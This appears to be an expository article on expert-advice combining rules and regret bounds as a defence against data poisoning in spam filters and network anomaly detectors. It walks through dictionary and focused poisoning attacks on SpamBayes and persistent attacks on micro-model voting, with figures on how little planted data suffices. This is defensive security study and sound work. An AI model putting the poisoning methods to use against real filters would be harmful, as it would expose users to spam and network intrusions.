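# Online learning with experts as a defence against adversarial drift in deployed classifiers

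## Poisoned streams, drifting data and the experts setting

Online learning with experts is a method for making a long series of predictions from several predictors when nobody knows in advance which will do well. A combining rule merges their predictions into one and, after each outcome, gives more weight to the predictors with better records. Computer scientists developed the theory in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Security researchers later proposed the method as a defence for deployed classifiers, which sort incoming items into classes such as spam and legitimate mail. The defence is for classifiers that keep learning from the items they receive, so anyone who can send them items has some influence over what they learn.

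### A filter that retrains every week

Because mail changes over time, a company might retrain its spam filter every Friday on that week's messages, using labels ("spam" or "legitimate") from staff reports or manual checks. Many learning methods assume stationarity, meaning that the data a classifier meets in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, point out that real data sources often break this assumption even without an attacker, and that an attacker with some control over the data can break it easily.

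Concept drift is a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and correct labels. If the company opens an office in Brazil, Portuguese mail starts to arrive and the data change. If the staff tire of a newsletter they once wanted and start reporting it, the messages look the same but their correct label changes. Adversarial drift is drift caused by an opponent who changes behaviour to get past the classifier now or to make it easier to get past later.

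One of the opponent's two broad methods is evasion, which means altering an item at the time of classification so that an unchanged classifier gets it wrong. For example, a spammer can get a message through a filter by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms or by changing the headers. However, the disguised sales pitch may sell less.

Poisoning, which Barreno and colleagues call a causative attack, means supplying or altering training data so that the learner learns the wrong thing. In one of their examples, a spammer who plans a campaign for watches first sends harmless messages that contain the same words in a different order. A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two texts apart, so after training on the harmless version as legitimate mail, it will tend to pass the spam. The attack works only if the operator retrains on the planted messages before the campaign starts.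 An attacker can also make the filter block a company's legitimate mail by filling obvious spam with ordinary business vocabulary, so that the filter associates those words with spam.

An attacker may need to control only a small part of the training set. Barreno and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Kearns and Li for a standard formal model of learning: an attacker with full control of a fraction e/(1 + e) of the training examples can in general prevent the learner from reaching an error rate of e. For a target of 1% error, that is slightly under 1% of the examples. Some learning systems fall outside the model, so the figure is more a warning about how little control an attacker might need than a prediction for any given filter.

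A filter that adapts quickly to real changes can also be easier to poison. Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a week, and one filter trains on the last week while another trains on the last fifty. If an attacker plants 1,000 messages in a single week, they make up 10% of the first filter's training set and 0.2% of the second's, so the slower filter looks much safer against this attack. If the 1,000 messages are instead a real change, such as the first week of mail from the Brazilian office, the shares are the same, but the slower filter keeps making mistakes for weeks while the faster one adjusts by the next Friday.

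Slow learning delays a sustained attack but does not prevent it. The fast filter drops planted messages after a week and the slow one keeps them for fifty weeks, so if an attacker sends 1,000 every week, they eventually make up 10% of both training sets. A filter with a single learning speed is vulnerable either to poisoning or to falling behind real changes in the mail, and the operator cannot tell from the volume of new mail alone whether a change is genuine.

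### Advice on predictions and advice on training data

One response is to run several filters side by side: the fast one, the slow one, a third that reads only the headers, a list of hand-written rules, and perhaps a verdict from an outside vendor. Each of these is an expert. *How to Use Expert Advice*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, uses the term for any prediction strategy whose output feeds a combined prediction, and the theory below does not require an expert to be accurate or even honest. Barreno and colleagues argued in 2010 that using several experts helps security because an attacker must then defeat a set of classifiers instead of one.

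An expert can advise on whether a new message is spam or on whether it should go into the training set at Friday's retraining. Both kinds of advice appear in work on poisoning. For example, Barreno and colleagues describe Reject On Negative Impact, a test for deciding whether to admit a message to the training set. It trains one classifier with the candidate message and one without it, compares the two on messages whose labels are known, and discards the candidate if including it causes substantially more errors.

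Experts' predictions are easier to score than their votes on which messages to admit to the training data. A prediction can be scored as soon as the label arrives. A vote to admit a message may cause harm weeks later, in combination with thousands of other messages, and if the message is kept out, nobody observes what it would have done. The theory of prediction with expert advice extends to votes on training data only where someone can assign a loss to each vote. It offers no guarantee for a system that simply admits whatever a majority of its experts approve.

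### The game and the first combining rules

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) presents the setting as a repeated game between a forecaster, here the combined learner, and an environment. The game has N experts and T rounds, and each round goes as follows.

1. The environment chooses the next message, its correct label and the advice of every expert. The learner sees the advice but not the label.
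2. The learner makes its own prediction.
3. The environment reveals the label.
4. The learner and every expert each incur a loss, a number between 0 and 1.

The simplest loss for the spam filter is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. An operator who minds losing mail more than receiving spam could instead assign a loss of 1 to a blocked legitimate message and 0.2 to a delivered spam message.

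The game assumes no probability model, so its results hold for every possible sequence of messages, whether they come from ordinary mail, an attacker or both. No rule can guarantee few errors on every sequence, because all the experts may fail on the same messages. The theory therefore measures regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single expert in hindsight.

The argument is easiest to see when one expert never errs, though the learner doesn't know which. The learner drops each expert at its first error and follows the majority of those that remain. Whenever the learner is wrong, at least half of the remaining experts were also wrong and are dropped. With N experts, the learner can therefore make at most log2 N errors, which is three for 10 experts and nine for 1,000.

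Every real filter eventually errs, so a rule that drops experts after one error would eventually drop them all. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) reduced an expert's weight instead. Every expert starts with weight 1, and the learner predicts the label with the larger total weight behind it. When the learner errs, it multiplies the weight of each expert that was wrong by a factor b between 0 and 1. The better experts gradually gain a larger share of the total weight, but since no weight ever reaches zero, later rounds can reverse a shift toward the wrong experts. With b at one half, the learner makes at most about 2.4 times (m + log2 N) errors, where m is the number of errors the best expert makes and N is the number of experts.

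The multiplier in front of m is a problem. Raising b towards one brings it down to 2 but no further, because the environment can predict the vote. If two experts always disagree, and the environment computes the weighted vote and always picks the opposite label, the learner is wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one expert is wrong in each round, so the better one makes at most T/2 errors.

Littlestone and Warmuth's remedy is for the learner to pick one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follow that expert's advice. In the two-expert example, the environment can still make the heavier expert wrong, but when the weights are close, this causes the learner to err only about half the time.

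*A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997) allows the environment, here the attacker, to choose the losses after seeing the learner's current probabilities, but not the random draw for the current round. The operator can therefore publish the weights without losing the guarantee, but has to keep the next draw secret.

### Multiplicative weights and the bound

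Freund and Schapire's Hedge rule is the standard form of multiplicative weights. Each expert i starts with weight w_i = 1/N. In every round the learner does the following.

1. It adds up the weights to get the total W, and sets p_i = w_i/W.
2. It picks one expert at random, expert i with probability p_i, and follows that expert's advice.
3. When the label arrives, it works out each expert's loss l_i. Its own expected loss for the round is the sum of p_i l_i over all experts.
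4. It multiplies each weight w_i by b raised to the power l_i.

An expert that is wrong (loss 1) keeps a fraction b of its weight, and an expert that is right (loss 0) keeps all of it. For example, three experts A, B and C start with equal weights, and b = 1/2. On the first message A and B are right and C is wrong, so the probabilities move from 1/3 each to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. On the second message only C is right, so the learner's expected loss is 0.8. The weights of A and B then halve, and all three experts have equal weights again.

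The bound comes from tracking the total weight W, which starts at 1 and can only shrink. When the learner's expected loss is large, the experts holding most of the weight are wrong, so W shrinks fast. But W can never fall below the weight of the best expert, which shrinks slowly, so the learner's total loss is limited.

For the upper limit on W, Freund and Schapire use the inequality b^r ≤ 1 − (1 − b)r, which holds for every r between 0 and 1 because the curve b^r lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints. Applying it to each weight and adding up gives, for one round,

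new W ≤ old W × (1 − (1 − b) × the learner's expected loss in that round).

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), multiplying over all T rounds gives

final W ≤ e^(−(1 − b)L),

where L is the learner's total expected loss. For the lower limit, the best expert began with weight 1/N and suffered total loss m, so it ends with weight (1/N) × b^m, and W is at least that large. Putting the two together,

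(1/N) × b^m ≤ e^(−(1 − b)L).

Taking logarithms and solving for L yields the bound:

**L ≤ (m ln(1/b) + ln N) / (1 − b).**

The bound depends on the number of experts only through its logarithm, so a large pool raises it only a little. The choice of b affects the bound more. The table gives the bound for 10 experts, rounded to whole errors.

| Discount factor b | Best expert makes 10 errors | Best expert makes 500 errors |
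|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 698 |
| 0.9 | 34 | 550 |
| 0.958 | 65 | 566 |

A severe discount works well if some expert is nearly perfect, because the learner finds that expert quickly, but it makes the learner overreact to each mistake if even the best expert errs often. Choosing the discount is therefore a version of the operator's original dilemma about speed, applied to the experts' weights instead of the training window.

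### The tuned form, with numbers

If the operator knows the number of rounds T in advance, there is a simpler bound. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi write b as e^(−h), so that a larger h means a heavier penalty, and use a sharper inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) for the shrinking of W. In each round ln W falls by at least h times the learner's expected loss, less a correction of h²/8. Over T rounds it therefore falls by at least hL − h²T/8. The best expert's surviving weight means that it cannot fall by more than hm + ln N. Rearranging,

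L ≤ m + (ln N)/h + hT/8.

The middle term shrinks as h grows, and the last term rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at h = √(8 ln N / T), and the result is

**L − m ≤ √((T/2) ln N).**

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove this for losses that are convex in the prediction. These include the expected error of a randomly picked expert, which is a weighted average of the experts' errors.

With 10 experts and 10,000 messages, the right-hand side is about 107, so if the best of the ten filters makes 500 errors, the combination makes at most about 607 in expectation. With 1,000 experts, the right-hand side rises to about 186, so adding 990 experts raises the bound by only 79 errors over 10,000 messages, even if all of them are useless. The bound on extra errors shrinks as a share of the mail as more messages arrive. With 10 experts and a million messages, it is about 1,073, or roughly one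 error per thousand messages.

The tuned discount is mild. For 10 experts and 10,000 messages, b is about 0.958, so each error reduces an expert's weight by about 4%. An expert has to make 54 more errors than a rival before its weight falls to a tenth of the rival's, which could take a long time in a working filter.

A deployed filter also has no fixed end date, so the operator does not know T. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the learner can instead lower h gradually over the rounds, but this roughly doubles the bound, to about 215 extra errors in the example. If the operator can safely assume that the best expert will make at most 500 errors in the 10,000 messages, a bound from Freund and Schapire, with b at about 0.91, reduces the limit to about 50 extra errors.

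Unequal starting weights also help. If an expert starts with a share w of the total weight, the bound for that expert contains ln(1/w) instead of ln N. An operator with good reason to rely on one of ten filters can give it half the total weight. This reduces the term for that filter from ln 10 (2.3) to ln 2 (0.7), but weakens the bounds for the others.

These figures are for expected errors, and the actual count depends on the random draws. Littlestone and Warmuth also bound the chance of an unlucky run. If the expected count is at most 607, the chance of more than 728 errors is at most about 3 in 10,000. However, this second bound requires that the sequence of messages not depend on how earlier draws came out. A spammer who watches which messages got through and adjusts the next batch violates that condition. The bound on the expected count still holds against such a spammer, so it seems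 safer to rely on here.

### What the bound assumes

The bound holds for any sequence of labels, including one that an attacker wrote. It limits disagreement with the scoring labels, which the learner uses to judge the experts' past advice, so it limits real errors only if those labels are correct. Littlestone and Warmuth treat the label that arrives at the end of each round as the correct prediction, and Barreno and colleagues assume that the learner can obtain true labels, for example by manual classification. That assumption is harder to justify for a filter that takes its labels from users because, as Christiano (2017) observes in *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, manipulative users can report high losses for good experts and low losses for bad ones.

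The other important condition is that the bound compares the learner with the best single expert, whose number of mistakes, m, can be large. If every filter retrains on the same poisoned mail and the best one misclassifies 3,000 of 10,000 messages, the learner may misclassify about 3,107 and still satisfy the guarantee. The operator has to supply at least one expert that the attack does not reach, and the combining rule can then find it.

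That expert also has to stay good, because the benchmark is one fixed expert for the whole period. Suppose the slow filter is perfect for the first 5,000 messages and wrong on all of the next 5,000, after an attacker has studied it, while the fast filter does the reverse. Someone who switched filters at the right moment would make no errors. Each filter alone makes 5,000, so with ten experts, none of them better than these two, the bound allows about 5,107. Littlestone and Warmuth's variant for such cases stops reducing an expert's weight once it falls below a set share of the total, so that an expert with a poor record can recover quickly when it becomes the best.

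## The 2010 Berkeley proposal to defend classifiers with experts

Security researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, took about four years to develop the proposal to use expert advice against poisoning. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) mentioned expert advice only as related work. They suggested other defences, such as penalising complicated classifiers and adding randomness to decisions, and described them all as speculative. They also warned that continuous training may make a classifier easier to poison, because an attacker can shape each change and gradual attacks are hard to notice.

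Two years later, *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008) presented expert advice as a defence for the case where the attacker has complete control of the training data. The 2010 article by Barreno and colleagues repeated the proposal and added that defenders can respond to a successful attack by designing a new expert against the weakness and adding it to the pool. The fullest version is in Nelson's doctoral thesis from later that year, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010).

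Under the proposal, the operator runs several classifiers, each with a different security property, and weights their predictions by past performance, as in the repeated game described earlier. The operator must commit to one method of updating the weights at the start, while the attacker can change plans each round.

### The argument and its two parts

Barreno argues that an attack on a pool of experts has to succeed "uniformly against the set of experts", because the combination does almost as well as whichever expert still works. An attacker also has little to poison directly in the combining rule, because it learns only one weight per expert, whereas a spam filter learns a score for each of many thousands of words.

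Barreno and colleagues split the combined classifier's loss into the best expert's loss and the regret, and treat these as separate problems. Most defences against poisoning, including Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), try to reduce the losses of individual classifiers, whereas the combining rule reduces only the regret. Nelson explains that the combination therefore has a low error rate if the average regret and the best expert's error rate are both low.

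The 2010 article states only that, for some versions of the game, average regret approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. It gives no figure for a finite number of messages and reports no experiment on the experts defence. It does report experiments on poisoning a real spam filter, which give some idea of how a pool of experts would fare.

### How SpamBayes learns from planted words

The filter is SpamBayes, an open-source program with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. It breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and headers. It records whether each token occurs in a message, but not how often or in what order.

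Nelson sets out the calculation. For each token, SpamBayes finds the share of spam messages that contain it and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The token's raw score is

spam share / (spam share + legitimate share).

A score near 1 indicates spam and a score near 0 indicates legitimate mail. Because a token that has appeared only once or twice is weak evidence, SpamBayes pulls the score towards 0.5. If n training messages contain the token, the adjusted score is

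(0.5 + n × raw score) / (n + 1).

To classify a new message, SpamBayes selects up to 150 tokens in the message with the most extreme scores. It combines those scores into a number between 0 and 1, using a statistical test that treats them as independent. By default, SpamBayes labels the message legitimate if the number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. An unsure label on legitimate mail is nearly as bad as a spam label for the user, who has to search for the message.

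Suppose a company trains SpamBayes on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "invoice" occurs in 200 of the legitimate messages and 10 of the spam messages, so its spam score is about 0.05. "Curitiba", a city where the company has just opened an office, occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam, so its score is about 0.08. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that contain both words, and the company trains on them, which makes them 1% of the training set. The score of "invoice" rises to about 0.35, and that of "Curitiba" to about 0.95. The scores of rare words are easy to change because the filter has little other evidence about those words.

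The staff in this example correctly label every planted message as spam. This meets the regret bound's condition on scoring labels, but it doesn't prevent this kind of poisoning, because the experts can still learn the wrong thing from the messages themselves.

### The dictionary and focused attacks

SpamBayes scores each token separately, so adding a word to a planted message does not weaken the message's effect on the other words, and the attacker can include as many words as will fit. A dictionary attack uses spam with a very large vocabulary. The attacker aims to block so much legitimate mail that the user turns the filter off and sees all the spam.

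Barreno and colleagues tested three vocabularies. The first was the English dictionary of the spelling checker Aspell. The second was a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and included slang and frequent misspellings. The third contained every possible token, an idealised attack because no real message could hold them all. Each training inbox held about 1,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the email of the energy company Enron. About ten messages in each inbox, or 1%, were attack messages. The table shows the effect on legitimate mail.

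| Attack | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

About ten messages of Usenet vocabulary were enough to stop the filter from labelling more than half of the legitimate mail as legitimate. The filter still caught at least 98% of spam under all three attacks, so an operator who checked only for missed spam would have seen an improvement.

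A focused attack targets one future message. For example, a firm competing for a contract might want a rival's bid to land in the customer's spam folder. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain, such as the names of the project and the bidder, and sends the customer spam that includes them. When attack mail again made up 1% of the training set, SpamBayes labelled 30% of the target messages legitimate if the attacker had guessed 30% of their tokens, and 5.8% if the attacker had guessed half.

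Both attacks assume that the attacker can write any message body but has little control over headers, and that the operator trains on the attack mail as spam. Nelson also tested an attacker whose messages enter the training set as legitimate mail. By supplying less than 10% of the training data, this attacker got nearly 90% of the target spam labelled as legitimate or unsure.

### Screening the training mail with RONI

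Barreno and colleagues did test one defence, RONI, which compares a filter trained with a candidate message to one trained without it. RONI drew three pairs of samples from an existing inbox, each pair with 100 messages for training and 100 for a quiz. For each pair, it measured how much the candidate changed the filter's accuracy on the quiz messages. It ran the same test on 50 ordinary messages to measure how much one message normally changes accuracy. It rejected any candidate whose average effect on accuracy, for either spam or legitimate mail, was more than three standard deviations below the median for the ordinary messages. The method seems to need a largely clean inbox to begin with, since a poisoned one would distort both the filters and the quiz.

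RONI rejected every dictionary message from all three vocabularies. The resulting filter labelled 95% of legitimate mail and 87% of spam correctly, compared with 97% and 80% for a filter that did not use RONI and was not attacked. RONI was much less effective against focused attacks, as the next table shows.

| Share of the target's tokens guessed | Targets labelled legitimate, no screening | Targets labelled legitimate, with RONI |
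|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 79% |
| 30% | 30% | 36% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 19% |
| 90% | 0% | 20% |
| 100% | 0% | 21% |

Barreno and colleagues think RONI misses more focused attacks than dictionary attacks because it measures each message's harm on a sample of quiz messages. A dictionary message worsens the filter's results on nearly all legitimate mail, so the harm shows up in any sample, whereas a focused message targets one future message that the quiz messages may not resemble. Even when the attacker guessed every token in the target message, RONI removed only a quarter of the focused attack mail.

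RONI also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail, and an unoptimised version increased training time about a hundredfold. It may also slow the filter's response to genuine drift. If a new type of spam looks unlike earlier spam and more like some legitimate mail, RONI may reject the examples that would most help the filter adapt.

### Testing the proposal on these attacks

The experts defence should work well against a dictionary attack if one expert uses RONI. Suppose a company runs two copies of SpamBayes, one with RONI and one without, on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and counts an unsure label as an error. If the idealised dictionary attack continues throughout and the measured rates hold, the copy without RONI makes about 4,770 errors and the copy with it about 900. With two experts, the regret bound limits the combination to about 59 more expected errors than the better copy, or about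 960 in total.

The regret guarantee does not rule out a focused attack, however, because regret depends on the total number of errors, regardless of which messages they affect. If the customer never sees the rival's bid, that is only one error in 10,000 messages, and the combined classifier can remain well within its guarantee.

The proposal's main weakness is that its guarantee depends on how accurate the best expert is. With five experts and 10,000 messages, the regret bound allows the combination to make about 90 more errors than the best expert. If one expert stays clean and errs on 3% of the mail, the combination makes at most about 390 errors, even if the attacker has ruined the other four. If all five learn from the same poisoned mail and the best errs on 30%, the limit is about 3,090.

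Regret also cannot serve as a warning sign. If all five experts make the same mistakes on the same 3,000 messages, the combination makes them too, and its regret is zero. To detect this, an operator has to track the combination's error rate against trusted labels.

How much harder five experts are to attack than one depends on how much the experts have in common. If poisoning each expert took a separate attack with an independent 50% chance of success, the attacker would poison all five about 3% of the time. If the same planted messages poison either all five or none, the attacker would poison all five 50% of the time, and the other four experts would add no protection. Real experts probably lie between these cases, and a later section looks at dependence between actual antivirus engines.

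### What diversity has to mean

Using different spam filters does not guarantee diverse experts. Nelson notes that the filter in the Thunderbird mail program, the learning component of SpamAssassin, and BogoFilter all use the same learning algorithm as SpamBayes. They differ mainly in how they break messages into tokens. If a company used all four as experts, a dictionary attack would probably damage the learning part of each one.

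Giving each expert a different part of the vocabulary would not help much either. SpamBayes scores tokens separately, so a message that contains the whole dictionary poisons every expert's part. The experts can therefore all fail under this attack even if they often disagree on ordinary mail.

The proposal needs experts diverse enough that at least one keeps a low error rate under each attack the operator expects. Hand-written rules could serve as one expert, since they do not learn from incoming mail and planted messages cannot change them. SpamAssassin already combines such rules with its learning component, and Nelson expects this to reduce the effect of the attacks. A filter that reads only headers could be another, as long as the attacker cannot control the headers. But a spammer can rewrite a message until it passes a fixed set of rules, and headers alone may not contain enough information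 to classify mail accurately.

Nelson informally calls experts "orthogonal" if each may be vulnerable alone but they are difficult to attack as a group. He suggests that they might use different features, kinds of model or training procedures, and that the designer should study the weaknesses of several candidates before choosing among them. He leaves open how to design such a set. One practical test would be to poison a copy of the training data, retrain every expert on it and see whether any still performs well, which accuracy on ordinary mail would not show.

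### What it costs to add experts

Adding a sixth expert raises the regret bound by only about five errors over 10,000 messages, but the bound assumes that every expert is present from the start. Barreno and colleagues propose adding experts after attacks succeed, and they do not specify what weight a new expert should receive.

The simplest option is to restart the combining rule with equal weights whenever the operator adds an expert. If the operator adds a sixth expert after 5,000 of the 10,000 messages, the bound on regret is about 63 errors before the restart and 67 after it, or 130 in total. If the operator starts with five experts and adds one after every 1,000 messages, the total is about 330. In return, the bound is measured against the best expert in each period, including the new ones. This may well be worth the extra errors, but an attacker who can keep forcing restarts can also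 keep the combination from settling on a good expert.

One advantage of restarts is that they erase old records. An expert built to resist attacks may be less accurate on ordinary mail, a trade-off that Barreno expects of most defences. Suppose a set of hand-written rules errs on 6% of messages and a learning filter errs on 3%. After 5,000 messages without an attack, the rules have made 150 more errors than the filter and have a much lower weight. If poisoning then raises the filter's error rate to 36%, its total errors will match those of the rules after about 500 more messages. For most of that time, the combination mainly follows the poisoned filter.

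A new expert also comes too late for mail that the attack has already blocked, and the operator can only build one after noticing the attack. Users will probably notice a dictionary attack within days, because their ordinary mail disappears. The operator may never learn of a focused attack, since the customer does not know that the missing bid was sent. Even if the operator does notice, the mail from the weeks of the attack includes the planted messages, so a new expert trained on all of it may learn the same mistakes as the others.

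## Network anomaly detectors that vote on their own training data

RONI needs labelled mail and a mostly clean inbox before it can screen new messages. The operator of a network intrusion detector usually lacks equivalent data, because nobody can check millions of packets by hand. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues at Columbia University proposed training many small detectors on different parts of the traffic and letting them vote on which packets should stay in the training data. These small detectors are the experts in this system, and a single detector trained on the remaining packets makes the final predictions.

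An anomaly detector learns what a server's ordinary traffic looks like and raises an alert when a packet differs from it. It can catch new attacks that do not yet have a signature, which is a stored pattern of a known attack. However, it treats all of its training traffic as normal, so if that traffic already contains an attack, the detector learns to accept it.

Cretu and colleagues tested the method on two detectors, Anagram and Payl. The lead author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection Sensors* (Ciocarlie, 2010), describes both. Anagram stores the short byte sequences that occur in the training traffic. It raises an alert when the share of a new packet's sequences missing from the store is above a threshold, set at 40% in these experiments. Payl records how often each byte value occurs in packets of a given length and raises an alert when a packet's frequencies are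 too far from that profile.

### Slices, micro-models and votes

The method assumes that any one attack occupies only a small part of a long training period. For example, a worm may flood a network for a day before administrators patch or disconnect the infected machines. The procedure has five steps.

1. Cut the training traffic into N time slices of equal length.
2. Train a separate copy of the detector on each slice. Cretu and colleagues call these copies micro-models.
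3. Let every micro-model label every packet in a second batch of traffic, with 0 for normal and 1 for abnormal.
4. Compute each packet's score, which is the weighted share of micro-models that labelled it abnormal.
5. Remove every packet whose score is above a threshold V, and train the final detector on the rest.

If L_i is the label from micro-model i and w_i is its weight, the score of a packet is

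**score = (w_1 L_1 + … + w_N L_N) / (w_1 + … + w_N).**

Simple voting gives every micro-model equal weight, while weighted voting uses the number of packets in each micro-model's slice as its weight. Unlike Hedge, neither scheme changes the weights in response to mistakes, so the regret bound does not apply. The protection depends on how many micro-models an attack can poison.

Suppose an attack appears in a share p of the slices, and the micro-models trained on those slices accept it as normal. If all the other micro-models label it abnormal, its score under simple voting is 1 − p. The vote removes the attack when this score is greater than V, which means p must be below 1 − V for the defence to work.

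For example, 500 hours of traffic split into 5-hour slices gives 100 micro-models. At V = 0.5, an attacker has to poison 50 of them to keep the attack in the training data. At V = 0.15, the attacker has to poison 85, which requires continuing the attack for about 425 of the 500 hours.

A low threshold also removes more legitimate traffic. Suppose people use an online form in 60 of the 100 slices, and its requests look unlike any other traffic to the server. The 40 micro-models trained on slices without the form label its requests abnormal, so the requests score 0.4. They stay in the training data at V = 0.5, but at V = 0.15 the vote removes them, and the final detector then raises an alert whenever someone uses the form. No threshold can separate the form from an attack that also appears in 60 slices, because the vote measures only how widely a kind of packet is spread over time.

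Slice length involves a similar trade-off. Short slices confine an attack to a smaller share of the micro-models, but a micro-model trained on too little traffic labels many ordinary packets as abnormal.

The condition on the poisoned share is also limited by its assumption that every clean micro-model recognises the attack as abnormal, which depends on the detector. Cretu and colleagues offer only the condition and experiments, whereas later work on partitioned training data used similar counting to derive formal guarantees.

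### Results on three university web servers

Cretu and colleagues recorded 500 hours of traffic at three web servers of a computer science department. The server www hosted the department's home page, www1 led to the students' pages, and lists hosted the mailing lists. They used the first 300 hours to train the micro-models, the next 100 to build the final detector and the last 100 to test it. They then swapped the last two parts and averaged the results. In the original split, the test traffic contained 99 attack packets among about 775,000 on www1, 70 among 656,000 on www, and 81 among 26,000 on lists.

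The table compares each detector with and without the vote, using three-hour slices and values of V between 0.15 and 0.45.

| Detector and server | Attacks detected, no vote | Attacks detected, with vote | False positives, no vote | False positives, with vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
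| Payl, www1 | 0% | 77% | 0.84% | 6.6% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.0% | 10% |
| Payl, lists | 64% | 87% | 64% | 2.4% |

Without the vote, Anagram missed every attack because the same kinds of attack were already in its training traffic. Adding signatures of known attacks from the intrusion detector Snort raised detection to only 17% to 20%. Payl improved less because some attacks had byte frequencies close to ordinary traffic's. Even a clean micro-model built on Payl may accept such an attack, so removing poisoned packets would not be enough to catch it.

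Payl's false positives on lists fell sharply because the vote removed packets of length 161 from the training data. The original detector had learned a poor profile for that length, which caused many false alerts. Without those packets, the final detector used the profile for the nearest remaining length.

These results probably show the method at its best, because Cretu and colleagues chose the values of V that gave the highest detection rates. An operator without labelled attacks could not do this. The rates also cover only four kinds of attack on the forum software phpBB that the researchers had identified in the traffic. In another test, they injected each of several well-known worms, including CodeRed, into a small share of the slices, and the detectors caught them all.

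Anagram produces many more false alerts than real ones, even with its low false-positive rate. An earlier workshop paper by the group, *Data Sanitization* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2007), reports 776 false alerts and 99 true ones with the vote in the 100 hours of test traffic, compared with 544 false alerts and no true ones without it. According to the paper, false positives may rise because the vote removes rare but legitimate events.

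The group handles false alerts with a shadow server, a copy of the real server with monitoring software that detects whether a packet carries out an attack. Only packets that trigger an alert go to the shadow server. If the monitoring software makes the shadow server 44 times slower, the average request on www1 takes about 4% longer when Anagram selects the packets and nearly four times as long when Payl does.

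Three-hour slices worked best overall, although any length from three to twelve hours worked equally well for Anagram on www1 at V = 0.45. Using only some of the 100 micro-models increased false positives. Weighted voting was slightly better than simple voting.

However, weighting by packet count may let an attacker gain voting weight by sending more packets. Suppose each of 100 slices contains 20,000 packets, and an attacker adds 180,000 packets, including the attack, to each of ten slices. The micro-models trained on those ten slices then hold about 53% of the total weight, compared with 10% in simple voting. That is enough to keep the attack in the training data at V = 0.5. Such a flood would be easy to notice, but the small gain from weighting may not justify the risk.

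### An attack that lasts through the training period

The vote fails if an attack is present in most of the slices. To test this, Cretu and colleagues put one of the phpBB attacks into every micro-model's training data and into the traffic used to build the final detector. With Anagram, weighted voting and V = 0.35, detection fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. False positives stayed the same or fell slightly, so an operator who watched only false alerts would not have noticed the drop in detection.

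The micro-models fail together because they all use the same learning method on traffic from the same server and differ only in the hours they cover. An attack present at all hours is therefore in every micro-model's training data.

This may take very little traffic. Anagram stores a byte sequence the first time it occurs, so one attack packet in a slice should be enough to poison that slice's micro-model. On a server like www1, one packet per slice would be 100 packets among more than two million. Sending a million copies in a single slice would achieve less, at least under simple voting, because it would poison only one micro-model.

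The attacker does have to repeat much the same bytes each time. Cretu and colleagues also tried a polymorphic attack, which changes its code with every copy. They generated 2,100 variants, put 20 into each of the 100 slices and added the remaining 100 to the traffic used for the final detector. Every micro-model labelled all 100 of these abnormal, because on average 82% of their byte sequences were new to it. The final detector performed exactly as it did without the variants.

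Ciocarlie suggests two local remedies for a persistent attack but tests neither. The first assumes that the attacker doesn't know the length or number of the slices and therefore sends the attack as often as possible. The operator would send a small random sample of the training packets to the shadow server and, if the server found an attack, retrain the micro-models without similar packets. If the operator checks one packet in 1,000 and the attacker sends 10,000 packets, the sample will almost certainly include at least one attack packet. If the attacker knows the slices and sends only 100 packets, the chance is about 10%.

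Against this better-informed attacker, Ciocarlie recommends active learning, in which the shadow server checks the packets the detector is least certain about. This might help while the attack is still spreading through the slices and the micro-models label it differently. Once it has reached every slice, all the micro-models will label it normal, and there may be no uncertainty left to trigger a check.

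### Exchanging models of abnormal traffic

Cretu and colleagues counter the persistent attack mainly with evidence from other sites. Each site trains a second model, of abnormal traffic, on the packets that its vote removes, and the sites exchange these models. If an attack lasts for weeks at one site but only a few hours at another, the second site's vote removes it, and that site's model of abnormal traffic can then help the first site recognise it. The sites do not exchange their models of normal traffic, because normal traffic differs too much from one server to another.

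A site can use the models it receives in two ways. In the direct method, it deletes from its own model of normal traffic every byte sequence that occurs in another site's abnormal model. This can also remove harmless sequences, because traffic that is common at one site may be rare at another. In the indirect method, the site removes the training packets that match any of the other sites' abnormal models and retrains its detector on the rest.

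To test both methods, Cretu and colleagues poisoned one of the three servers at a time with each of the four phpBB attacks and assumed the other two were clean. Detection rose to 100% on every server with either method. The table gives average results for Anagram.

| Server | Attacks detected while poisoned | False positives while poisoned | False positives, direct method | False positives, indirect method |
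|---|---|---|---|---|
| www1 | 45% | 0.10% | 0.24% | 0.10% |
| www | 52% | 0.27% | 0.71% | 0.26% |
| lists | 48% | 0.25% | 0.48% | 0.10% |

Ciocarlie's thesis gives slightly different false-positive rates, most notably 0.16% for the direct method on lists. The indirect method is more precise but took between 11 and 33 minutes, compared with less than half a minute for the direct method.

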